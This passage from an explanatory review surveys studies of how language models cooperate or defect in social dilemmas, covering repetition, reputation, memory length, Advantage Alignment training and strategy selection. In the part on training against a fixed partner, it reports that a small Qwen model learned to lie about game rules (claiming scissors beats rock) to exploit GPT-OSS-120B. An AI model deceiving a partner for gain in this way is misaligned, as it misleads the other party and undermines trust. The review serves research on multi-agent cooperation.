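The experiment would also need many more games than some earlier studies used. Researchers would need about 390 independent games in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in first-move cooperation from 50 to 40 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would have to repeat the test with models from several developers, since switching on reasoning has had very different effects in Qwen and Claude.

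## How reasoning models respond to repetition, memory and reputation

A selfish player that reasons well should defect in a one-shot dilemma, so defection there is weak evidence of how reasoning models behave when the future matters, which is the second point of dispute. If reasoning only draws a model's attention to its next payoff, the model should defect in repeated games too. But if reasoning helps it foresee how partners will respond, it should cooperate more when the game repeats and stop when cooperation no longer benefits it. To tell which is true, researchers have to change the structure of the game and see whether the same models change their behaviour.

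### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues made this comparison with a benchmark called CoopEval, which uses four dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the small traveler's dilemma described earlier, a public goods game with three players and a factor of 1.5, and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Models played each dilemma once, then under four arrangements that give a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

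With repetition, the same two players have a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round and can see their last three rounds. A player that defects gains 1 point now and risks losing 1 point in every later round.

With reputation, each player meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A defector gains 1 point, but its next three partners can see the defection. If they all defect in response, it can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points. In one version, players saw only the partner's past actions and those of its opponents. In a fuller version, they also saw those opponents' records, and so on, which lets a player tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment.

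A mediator plays on behalf of any player that delegates its move, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| Own choice | Partner delegates | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

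Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too.

A contract moves points between players depending on what they do. If a defector must give its partner 2 points, a player earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

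Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four arrangements. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, then each arrangement has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of the better outcome and uses only credible threats. For repetition and reputation, the theorem also requires a high enough chance of another round, and for reputation it requires the fuller records. With only three rounds of history, as in the experiments, they prove a weaker result for repetition and reputation, in which the threats need not be credible. In theory, then, the arrangements are about equally capable of supporting cooperation.

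### What the models did

The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points and paired the models in every combination. The next table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 100 is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column gives the average after selection increased the share of higher-earning models.

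| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one-shot) | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

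In the one-shot games, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time. It free-rode in about 80 percent of its public goods games, whereas it had contributed in 96 of 100 such games in Li and Shirado's study. The instruction to maximise its own points may explain much of that difference. That instruction also makes defection the correct answer in a one-shot game, so these results are not evidence that the models are selfish without it.

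Repetition raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 10 to 77 percent, with the same payoffs and instruction. This is strong evidence that models which defect in one-shot games can cooperate under other conditions. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.77 points a round in the repeated game both with and without reasoning, so it didn't need to reason before each move to benefit from repetition.

The models cooperated less in the three-player public goods game, at a rate of 33 percent. This game also requires more trust. By the calculation in the section on game theory, a selfish player should contribute only if each of its two partners has at least a 50 percent chance of using grim trigger, compared with 25 percent for the single partner in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often free-rode in the first round, before they had seen another player do so.

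In the trust game, the pair earns 20 points in total if the first player invests, whether or not the second player shares, and 8 if the first player doesn't invest. The score of 89 percent under repetition therefore means that first players usually invested, but it doesn't directly measure how often second players shared.

Contracts had the highest average, but they are the weakest evidence of foresight. Once a contract makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does, a model only needs to compare the payoffs of a single round. About 81 percent of the proposed contracts in the prisoner's dilemma did this, and 94 percent in the public goods game. Contracts can also divide the gains very unevenly. Full cooperation in the public goods game earns each player 1.5 points, but under contracts Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude 0.85. Claude's average is less than it would have earned if nobody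 had contributed, though it has a wide margin of error. Mediators did less well mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often did not delegate to them.

The selection test started with equal shares of all six models and let the better earners spread for 1,000 steps. In the one-shot games, this removed the little cooperation there was, because GPT-4o earned less than the models that exploited it. Under the three arrangements tested, models that cooperated with one another did best, and the final populations captured nearly all of the possible gain. The models did not learn during this process, so the result shows that some of them already cooperate reliably with each other once less dependable partners are gone.

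### When partners change

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 77 percent with a fixed partner to 41 percent when partners changed every round. In the traveler's dilemma, models with changing partners did no better than in the one-shot game. With fuller records, models did even worse in all four dilemmas.

The calculation above shows that a defector could still expect to lose more than it gained, provided that partners treat a player with a good record better than one with a bad record. The models did this only partly. They defected against 80 to 100 percent of partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. This made a good record less rewarding than it should have been and weakened the incentive to keep one.

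A player that punishes a defector by defecting gets a defection on its own record, and its next partner may punish it in turn. The fuller records would let that partner see that the punishment was deserved, but the lower cooperation rate suggests that models did not use them this way. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasons. When partners changed, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in their reasons for 58 percent of decisions, and reciprocity in almost none.

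### Whether the length of the future matters

Game theory predicts that cooperation is easier in repeated games than in one-round games, and that it becomes easier as the chance of another round rises. Tewolde and colleagues tested continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. With fixed partners, cooperation rates were 86, 77 and 84 percent, with no trend. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in all three cases because each probability is above the threshold of one half. But for cooperation to be the better choice, the chance that the partner uses grim trigger has to be at least 43 percent at 0.7 and only 11 percent at 0.9, so a careful player had some reason to cooperate more in games that were likely to last longer.

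With changing partners, cooperation fell from 54 to 41 to 32 percent as the continuation probability rose. The researchers call this counterintuitive, but the scoring may explain part of it. They gave earlier rounds more weight because later rounds were less likely to happen. The first round therefore makes up about 30 percent of the score at a continuation probability of 0.7 and little more than 10 percent at 0.9. If models cooperate less over time, the score will fall as the continuation probability rises, even if they play the same way at each probability.

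A better test includes games on both sides of the threshold. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which a match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round. They told the models this chance and asked them to maximise their total score. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner nothing. Ignoring a limit of 30 rounds, the expected totals against grim trigger are as follows.

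| Chance of ending | Always cooperating | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

A selfish player should therefore cooperate with such a partner in the first two kinds of match and defect in the third.

Payne and Alloui-Cros's main tournaments had 24 players: two copies each of one OpenAI model, one Google model and ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each of five phases, the strategies with the best average scores gained copies at the expense of the worst. The researchers report that Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions, exploiting cooperative partners and retaliating against defectors. OpenAI's models cooperated much more consistently, which hurt them badly in hostile conditions. In a later tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was even more forgiving but finished ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

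So the most cooperative models were not the ones that responded best to the incentives. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers ran each combination of model generation and ending probability only once and tested no models newer than GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A player's score also depended on which other strategies had survived to that phase.

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 written explanations and found that models often discussed both the chance of the match ending and the partner's likely strategy. They conclude that this reasoning guided the choices. However, a model can consider the future and still weigh it incorrectly. In one match with a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected against a version of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. It explained that it should maximise its short-term points because the match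 might end soon. If it had defected in the previous round, returning to cooperation would have earned it an average of 9.3 points, compared with 5.6 for defecting for the rest of the match.

### Generous and extortionate partners

A model that understands a repeated game should also treat different partners differently. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, from October 2026, compared three older models without reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each game was a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and its partner earned 2.

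The partners followed scripts. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections, while an extortionate one used the kind of extortion strategy described earlier. Before the game, the researchers described the partner as cooperative or competitive, or said nothing about it. The partner's face showed joy, regret or anger after each round, or stayed neutral.

The reasoning models cooperated 91.2 percent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 percent with extortionate ones. Reputation mattered less, with 61.9 percent cooperation when it was good and 41.5 percent when it was bad. Facial expressions made no clear difference overall, though they had influenced the older models. The paper reports 74.4 percent cooperation with generous partners for the older models, from an analysis that also included human players. The reasoning models' choices therefore depended more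 on what the partner did than the older models' choices did.

Adapting to a partner's strategy doesn't always increase a player's payoff. Press and Dyson showed that a player facing a fixed extortion strategy earns most by always cooperating. The reasoning models defected in more than four fifths of the rounds against such a strategy, which lowered their own payoffs as well as their partners'. Their explanations suggest that they were trying to change the partner's behaviour. In one, Claude 4.6 said it answered a defection with a defection to signal that it would not tolerate exploitation and to give the partner a reason to cooperate. This was a sensible plan because the researchers had told the models that they were playing a person, but it could not work because the partner was a script with a fixed strategy.

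As a check, the study also included the harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does, so a player that understands the payoffs should always cooperate. The reasoning models cooperated in every round, but the older models did so only about 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o sometimes defected because both players had defected in the previous round and it judged that repeating the move would be safer. It was evidently following the pattern of play rather than the payoffs, and part of the older models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may also have come from following the pattern.

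This is good evidence that the newer models can tell the two games apart, but it is less clear that reasoning before each move is the cause. When the researchers reduced the amount of thinking, the newer models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game, so part of the improvement probably came from training. The reasoning models also played only one harmony game in each condition. In the main games, only the reasoning models had to explain every decision.

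### How longer memories change cooperation

Players need some memory to reward cooperation and punish defection. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether more memory increases cooperation, using seven models and four dilemmas of the same kinds as in CoopEval. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. Two or three copies of a model played up to 500 rounds together. The prompt gave a 99 percent chance of another round and instructed the models to aim for long-term rewards. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices for five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

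| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |

In all five cases, a short history raised cooperation sharply, as expected from players that reciprocate. In the last three, a longer history lowered it again. Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations as showing this "memory curse". Some of these effects are small. For Mistral-7B in the trust game, cooperation fell only from 37.8 to 34.8 percent as the history grew from two to 80 rounds.

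Longer memory could reduce cooperation by keeping old defections in view. Suppose a player cooperates only if it can see no defections. If it remembers two rounds, it will cooperate again after two rounds without a defection, so its short memory works like forgiveness. If it remembers 80, a single defection stays visible for 80 rounds, and the player behaves almost as if it were using grim trigger. Consistent with this, when the researchers paired a copy of Llama-4-Scout that saw two rounds with one that saw 80, the copy with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less.

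The decline could also have come from the length of the prompt. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the trust game in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This rules out length as the main cause, but it doesn't show that the models were reacting irrationally to old defections, because a rational player who saw 78 rounds of cooperation would also have good reason to trust its partner.

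In the main experiment, models had to write out their reasoning before each choice. When the researchers asked for only the choice, cooperation generally declined less as the history grew. The difference was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, which, with 80 rounds in view, cooperated 6.9 percent of the time with written reasoning and 100 percent without it. Reasoning lowered cooperation by 77.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 64.7 for Gemma-3-12B. Each model's figures come from the game in which reasoning lowered its cooperation most. In the other three games, Llama cooperated fully with 80 rounds in view even when it wrote out its reasoning.

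Liu and colleagues suggest that models list past defections in their written reasoning, which makes retaliation easier to justify. Similarly, in the study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, a model reasoned itself out of recognising tit-for-tat as mutual defections accumulated. Written reasoning can therefore lower cooperation after a long and hostile record, even though the model expects hundreds more rounds.

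The content of the reasoning also seems to matter. In the combinations that stayed cooperative, models wrote more about the long term and less about risk and past behaviour. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking explanations from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in that game, from 16.6 to 95.9 percent in the traveler's dilemma, and from 34.8 to 100 percent in the trust game.

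The researchers selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98 percent of those examples ended in cooperation. Games between copies of the trained model therefore can't show whether Mistral learned to look ahead or simply learned to cooperate.

### Fixed habits and responses to incentives

The same problem affects any study in which a model plays only copies of itself. Copies of a model that always cooperates will cooperate with each other 100 percent of the time, and so will copies of a model that plays tit-for-tat. The two behave differently only if a partner defects. Researchers can't distinguish either one from a selfish player that has calculated that cooperating will raise its own score, unless they also test a game where it doesn't.

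Huynh and colleagues tested five models in such games: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In their threshold game, described earlier, players lose their savings with probability p if the group misses its target. Each player's equal share of the target is 20 of their 40 units, and paying it is worthwhile for the group only if p is at least one half.

The models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk (p), except for Grok, which usually gave much more. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games when p was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1. Four of the five models contributed even when p was 0, where missing the target had no consequences and every unit they gave was lost. Great caution might explain giving 20 units to avoid a small chance of losing everything, but it doesn't explain contributing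 when there was no risk.

The prompt called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target, and never told players what to aim for, so the models might have been following instructions. Neutral wording made little difference, but telling players that only their own final payoff mattered changed their behaviour considerably. The table shows the average number of units each player contributed.

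| Model | p = 0, original prompt | p = 0, goal stated | p = 0.1, goal stated | p = 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the goal was stated, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing when there was no risk, but they gave the same amount at 10 percent risk as at 90 percent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a small amount at low risk to an equal share at high risk. Grok gave nearly everything it had in all four cases.

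Several of these models could identify which of two plans had the higher payoff but did not act on this under the original prompt. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna even changed their answers as the risk changed. Testing only whether a model can identify the action with the higher payoff can therefore overestimate how strategically it will play.

Qwen's play shows that defection can also be a habit. Its groups contributed on schedule for nine rounds, but almost every player gave nothing in the tenth, so they reached the target in only 2 percent of games. If the other five players each give their 2 units in the last round, a selfish player should do the same, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where it should defect. Giving 2 leaves the player with 20 units for certain. Giving nothing leaves it with 22, but the group misses the target, and at p = 0.9 the player then has a 90 percent chance of losing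 them all, for an expected 2.2. Qwen gave nothing in the last round as often when its contribution was needed as when it wasn't.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners of the same type. The models chose the contributions that would earn them the most in only 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all of those the best plan was an equal share. The models reacted to their partners. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 percent. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player that always chose the best reply.

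These results are less favourable to the models than those of Tewolde and colleagues, but the two studies don't contradict each other. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, while most of the games run by Huynh and colleagues gave the models no goal. Qwen and Grok also ran in versions without reasoning. A model can therefore respond strongly to whether it will meet its partner again but hardly at all to the size of the stakes, especially if it hasn't been given a goal.

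## Whether cooperation survives further training and selection

A language model that cooperates today may stop if its developer trains it further with its own payoff as the reward, or if users switch to whichever model gets the highest payoff. Small independent learners often fell into mutual defection, whereas learning-aware agents, which account for how other agents learn, learned to cooperate. The third dispute is whether these results carry over to language models, which start with habits learned from human text, and whether their cooperation lasts when people copy the agents with the highest payoffs.

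### Training each model on its own reward

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games of ten rounds each. They used a version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The model plays several games from the same starting conditions, and training makes the moves from the higher-earning games more likely. Each model played against itself, but the two sides were independent learners, meaning that each learned only from its own reward.

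One game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the options A and B and didn't name the game, so that the models couldn't simply repeat what their training data said about it.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its kind, and both players can see all the values. They make their requests at the same time, and if they ask for more than is available, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

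In Trust-and-Split, two players request shares of ten coins whose values are hidden. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before requesting coins, and both see the hands and requests afterward.

Players gain little by being greedy in Trust-and-Split. If both players request all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand requests nothing, it gives up 5 points and its partner gains 50. Two players who always do this average 50 points each per round, while two greedy players average 27.5. Against a partner using grim trigger, a player with the losing hand should give up its coins as long as the chance of another round is at least 18 percent.

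Ordinary training still led every model to greedy play in all three games. The models told each other the truth about their hands in Trust-and-Split and then requested all the coins. The fixed number of rounds doesn't seem to be the reason, because the researchers found no difference when the length of the games varied at random.

The evidence that training destroyed existing cooperation comes mainly from the prisoner's dilemma, where every model started above the greedy payoff and then declined. In the other two games, the Qwen models rose above the greedy payoff and then fell back. The Llama and Gemma models had little cooperation to lose in those games, since they started with low scores and went straight to greedy play.

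### How Advantage Alignment weights a move

LOLA, the learning-aware method described earlier, is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, which adds one term to ordinary training.

A player's advantage in a round measures how much more it earned from that round onward than in the comparison games. Ordinary training makes a move more or less likely in proportion to the player's own advantage, A1. Advantage Alignment also uses the partner's advantage, A2:

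weight of the move in round t = A1(t) + βγ × A2(t) × [γ × A1(t − 1) + γ² × A1(t − 2) + …]

The number β sets the strength of the new term, and γ, which is slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The sum in brackets is positive if the player has recently done better than usual and negative if it has done worse.

Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values used in the prisoner's dilemma, and a move leaves the player 0.5 worse off but its partner 2 better off. Ordinary training would make this move less likely. If the player's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the sum in brackets is 1.8 and the new term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 1.62. The total weight is then +1.12, so the move becomes more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total weight is −2.12, and the move's probability falls faster than under ordinary training. The agent therefore learns to help its partner after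 good rounds and to stop after bad ones, much as tit-for-tat does.

A large β causes a different problem. The term is also positive when an agent harms its partner after a bad round, because both factors are negative, so an agent can increase the term by doing badly itself. The researchers therefore chose the smallest β that reliably kept agents from playing greedily in each game.

The agent played about half of its training games against earlier versions of itself. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the trained agent plays without that access.

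### What the trained agents earned

Qwen-2.5-7B was trained with Advantage Alignment from eight random starting points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents averaged 2.96 points a round when playing one another, where full cooperation earns 3. Agents trained without the term that Advantage Alignment adds averaged 1. The next table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the first player's score before the second's.

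| First player | Second player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Always cooperative | Greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |

The greedy and always-cooperative players in Split No-Comm were fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split, they were models: the greedy player was trained on its own reward, and the always-cooperative player on the sum of both players' rewards.

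Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners and earned much more with one another than greedy agents earned together. But they partly exploited partners that always cooperated, so they cooperate because they expect the partner to respond to their actions, not out of concern for the partner.

The averages also don't show that two of the eight Trust-and-Split training runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50.

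These payoffs suggest that agents trained with Advantage Alignment could spread if people copied higher earners. Suppose a population contains only these agents and greedy agents, and they meet in random pairs to play Trust-and-Split. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment earns 1.3 points less than a greedy agent would against a greedy partner, but 11.6 points more against a partner of its own kind. It therefore earns more on average once its kind makes up about 10 percent of the population, or about 2 percent in Split No-Comm. These thresholds are only calculations from average payoffs, and Piche and colleagues did not run such a selection test.

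The researchers tested whether a new agent could learn to exploit a fixed partner. A small Qwen model trained on its own reward played Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger reasoning model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit its partner. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In one printed example, the larger model's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying. The researchers didn't test higher reasoning effort, which might have exposed the lie.

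When the fixed partner had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent could not gain by being greedy and learned to cooperate. Language models can therefore learn the kind of reciprocity that earlier work found in small networks. But the positive results come only from Qwen-2.5 models in two-player games. With the same settings, all three training runs on Olmo3-7B broke down and the model produced malformed text.

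### Training on the group's reward

Rewarding each agent for the total that both earn removes the dilemma during training. A move that loses an agent 5 points and gains its partner 50 then counts as a gain of 45. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points when paired with one another, but they did badly against greedy partners, as the table shows.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) used a shared reward on a much larger scale. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine copies on tasks such as programming, research and trading. Every team member received the same credit, based on the team's result. The company then tested how versions saved during training behaved in social dilemmas they had not been trained on.

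In a public goods game without punishment, contributions averaged about 50 percent of the endowment at training step 50, 81 percent at step 100, 31 percent at step 150, and 50 to 53 percent at steps 186 to 200, the end of training. Whether training seems to have raised or lowered cooperation therefore depends on which steps are compared. The agents started generously at every training step tested, but the share of games in which nobody contributed in the final round rose from 23 percent at step 100 to 71 percent from step 150 onward.

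When agents could punish one another, they contributed between 94 and 97 percent at every step of training. How much the model contributed therefore depended much more on punishment than on how long it had trained. Contributions alone don't show how well the groups did, because punishment can destroy more than the extra contributions add, as it did for o3-mini.

The trend is clearer in the stag hunt. Eight agents each chose between a hare, which guaranteed 4 tokens, and a stag, which paid off only if at least six chose it. Over training, the share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent. If each of an agent's seven partners independently chooses the stag 56 percent of the time, the required five or more do so only about a third of the time. An agent that expects this has good reason to choose the hare even if it wants the group to succeed.

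The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. Later versions wrote about 1,100 words before deciding, up from about 700, and nearly all of them mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff. They did not use more explicitly self-interested language. The agents thus reasoned longer and cooperated less, more out of distrust than greed. The training also changed the model in other ways, so the longer reasoning may not have caused the decline in cooperation.

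The shared reward made agents more helpful to their own teams. During training, the share of team tasks in which an agent planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 to about 60 percent. This helpfulness extended only partly to outsiders. In a game between two teams, agents spent far fewer tokens harming the other team as training went on, but they never put more than 1 percent of their tokens into a pool that benefited everyone.

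General Reasoning tested its own model and had no comparison model trained the same way on individual rewards. The results show how cooperation changed during this training, but not how much of the change came from sharing the reward.

### What ordinary post-training changes

Most developers first train a base model to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers, and finally on preferences or rewards. They don't train it on social dilemmas. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions from these three stages in seven families of open models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds.

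Showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after the imitation stage and 11 points in the final versions. These are averages over six games with two choices each. Most of this growth from 1 to 11 points came before training on preferences or rewards began, so reinforcement learning can't be its main source.

It is less clear that the base models were truly more cooperative. In a donation game with 40 rounds visible, they helped the others in 53 to 54 percent of choices, however much each donation was worth, which is close to the rate expected from choosing at random. The final versions helped in only 9 to 12 percent.

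In the public goods game, the later versions of the models reduced their contributions more when contributing became less profitable. Post-training may therefore have taught the models to respond to payoffs, which makes them cooperate less when they expect little return. But random choice by the base models can't explain all the results, because they cooperated about 87 percent of the time in a game that required a minimum number of contributors.

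### When users copy the agents that earn more

Selection can change how agents behave even if nobody trains the models further. Willis and colleagues studied this by having Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in advance. Each model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program that played all 20 rounds. The researchers requested half of the strategies, which they call Collective, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and the other half, which they call Selfish, with words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic".

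Writing each strategy only once made large groups cheap to run. The researchers collected 9,216 strategies for three games and used low reasoning effort to save money, so the results don't show whether longer reasoning would produce better strategies. The results also don't show which attitude a model would choose for itself.

The programs knew how many opponents had cooperated in each round but not which ones. A typical Collective strategy written by Claude for the public goods game contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half of its opponents do. A typical Selfish strategy written by GPT keeps its money in the first round and permanently stops contributing after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of its opponents contribute. A group made up entirely of these Selfish strategies never contributes.

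The researchers first mixed Collective and Selfish strategies from the same model in groups of up to 256. In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's groups did much worse once the share of Collective strategies fell to about 40 percent. Gemini's groups earned high payoffs even when every strategy was Selfish, because many of its Selfish strategies began by contributing.

They then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, who played in random groups of either 4 or 64. After four games, each user compared earnings with another user picked at random and could copy that user's model and attitude. With earnings on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of copying was

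1 / (1 + e^−(other user's earnings − own earnings))

A user therefore copied a peer half the time when the two were equally successful, and 73 percent of the time when the peer had the largest possible lead. Occasional random changes kept every option available. The table shows averages from the last 100 of 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare scaled from 0 to 100.

| Game | Group size | Users with Collective strategies | Welfare |
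|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4 |
| Threshold | 4 | 18% | 57 |
| Threshold | 64 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91 |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15 |

In groups of 64, Selfish strategies took over in all three games and welfare was low. The threshold game looks better than the public goods game only because of how welfare is scaled. A score of zero there represents a group one cooperator short of the threshold, so a group of 64 in which nobody cooperates scores about 24, and a score of 23 shows no benefit from cooperation.

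Welfare can be high even when many users adopt strategies labeled Selfish. In groups of four sharing a resource, 84 percent of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with its Selfish strategies, and welfare was 91.

### Why larger groups turned selfish

The public goods game multiplied contributions by 2 regardless of group size. In a group of four, as in Li and Shirado's game, a contributor breaks even if it prompts one extra contribution. In a group of 64, it recovers only about 0.03 of each unit it gives and has to prompt 31 extra contributions to break even. It also has far less influence in the larger group, because it makes up less than 2 percent of what each partner sees, compared with a third in the group of four.

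Willis and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that Collective users in small groups sometimes meet only one another by chance, earn a lot, and attract imitators. If half the population is Collective, the other three members of a group of four are all Collective about one time in eight, but the other 63 members of a group of 64 practically never are.

However, such luck should matter less when users play more games before comparing earnings. Raising the number of games from 4 to 16 left the Collective share in groups of four at 40 percent and lowered welfare only from 65 to 63. This suggests that small groups did better mainly because conditional strategies could respond to individual players.

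Cooperation in large groups also requires more trust. If cooperation can last all 20 rounds, the calculation in the section on game theory implies that a selfish player in a group of four should contribute at first when each partner has at least about a 30 percent chance of using grim trigger. In a group of 64, that chance must be at least about 95 percent. A more forgiving rule, such as contributing while at least half of the others do, allows cooperation to continue despite a few defectors but doesn't punish them for free-riding.

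### Why selection raised welfare in CoopEval

In the study by Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, selection among the same six models removed cooperation from one-shot games but made it nearly complete under repetition, mediators and contracts. Copying higher earners therefore favours whatever behaviour earns more, whether selfish or cooperative, and that depends on what happens to a player that defects.

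Games in CoopEval had only two or three players. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player could retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else, and a contract could penalize the defector directly, so the players who earned more were mostly cooperative.

In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, a player could respond to defection only by keeping its own money, which takes the same amount from every other member, whether that member contributed or not. In a group of 64, withholding one unit lowers a defector's payoff by only about 0.03, far less than the 0.97 it gains by not contributing. The defector therefore stays ahead and attracts imitators unless many others also withdraw, in which case the cooperators lose as much as the defector does.

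The effects of group size and anonymity therefore depend on each other. Anonymity matters less in a group of four, where each player's choice visibly affects the total. A group of 64 might still cooperate if its members could punish or exclude individual defectors. The two studies can't show how much each factor contributed, because they also used different models and instructions. CoopEval's models aimed to maximise their own points, while the strategies in the other study followed a requested attitude.

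Willis and colleagues suggest that large populations of agents will need reputations, ways to communicate or limits on what agents can do, but they leave testing these to later work. Reputation may be the hardest to make work, because the models in CoopEval cooperated much less with changing partners than with fixed ones.

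## When agents compete for a scarce resource

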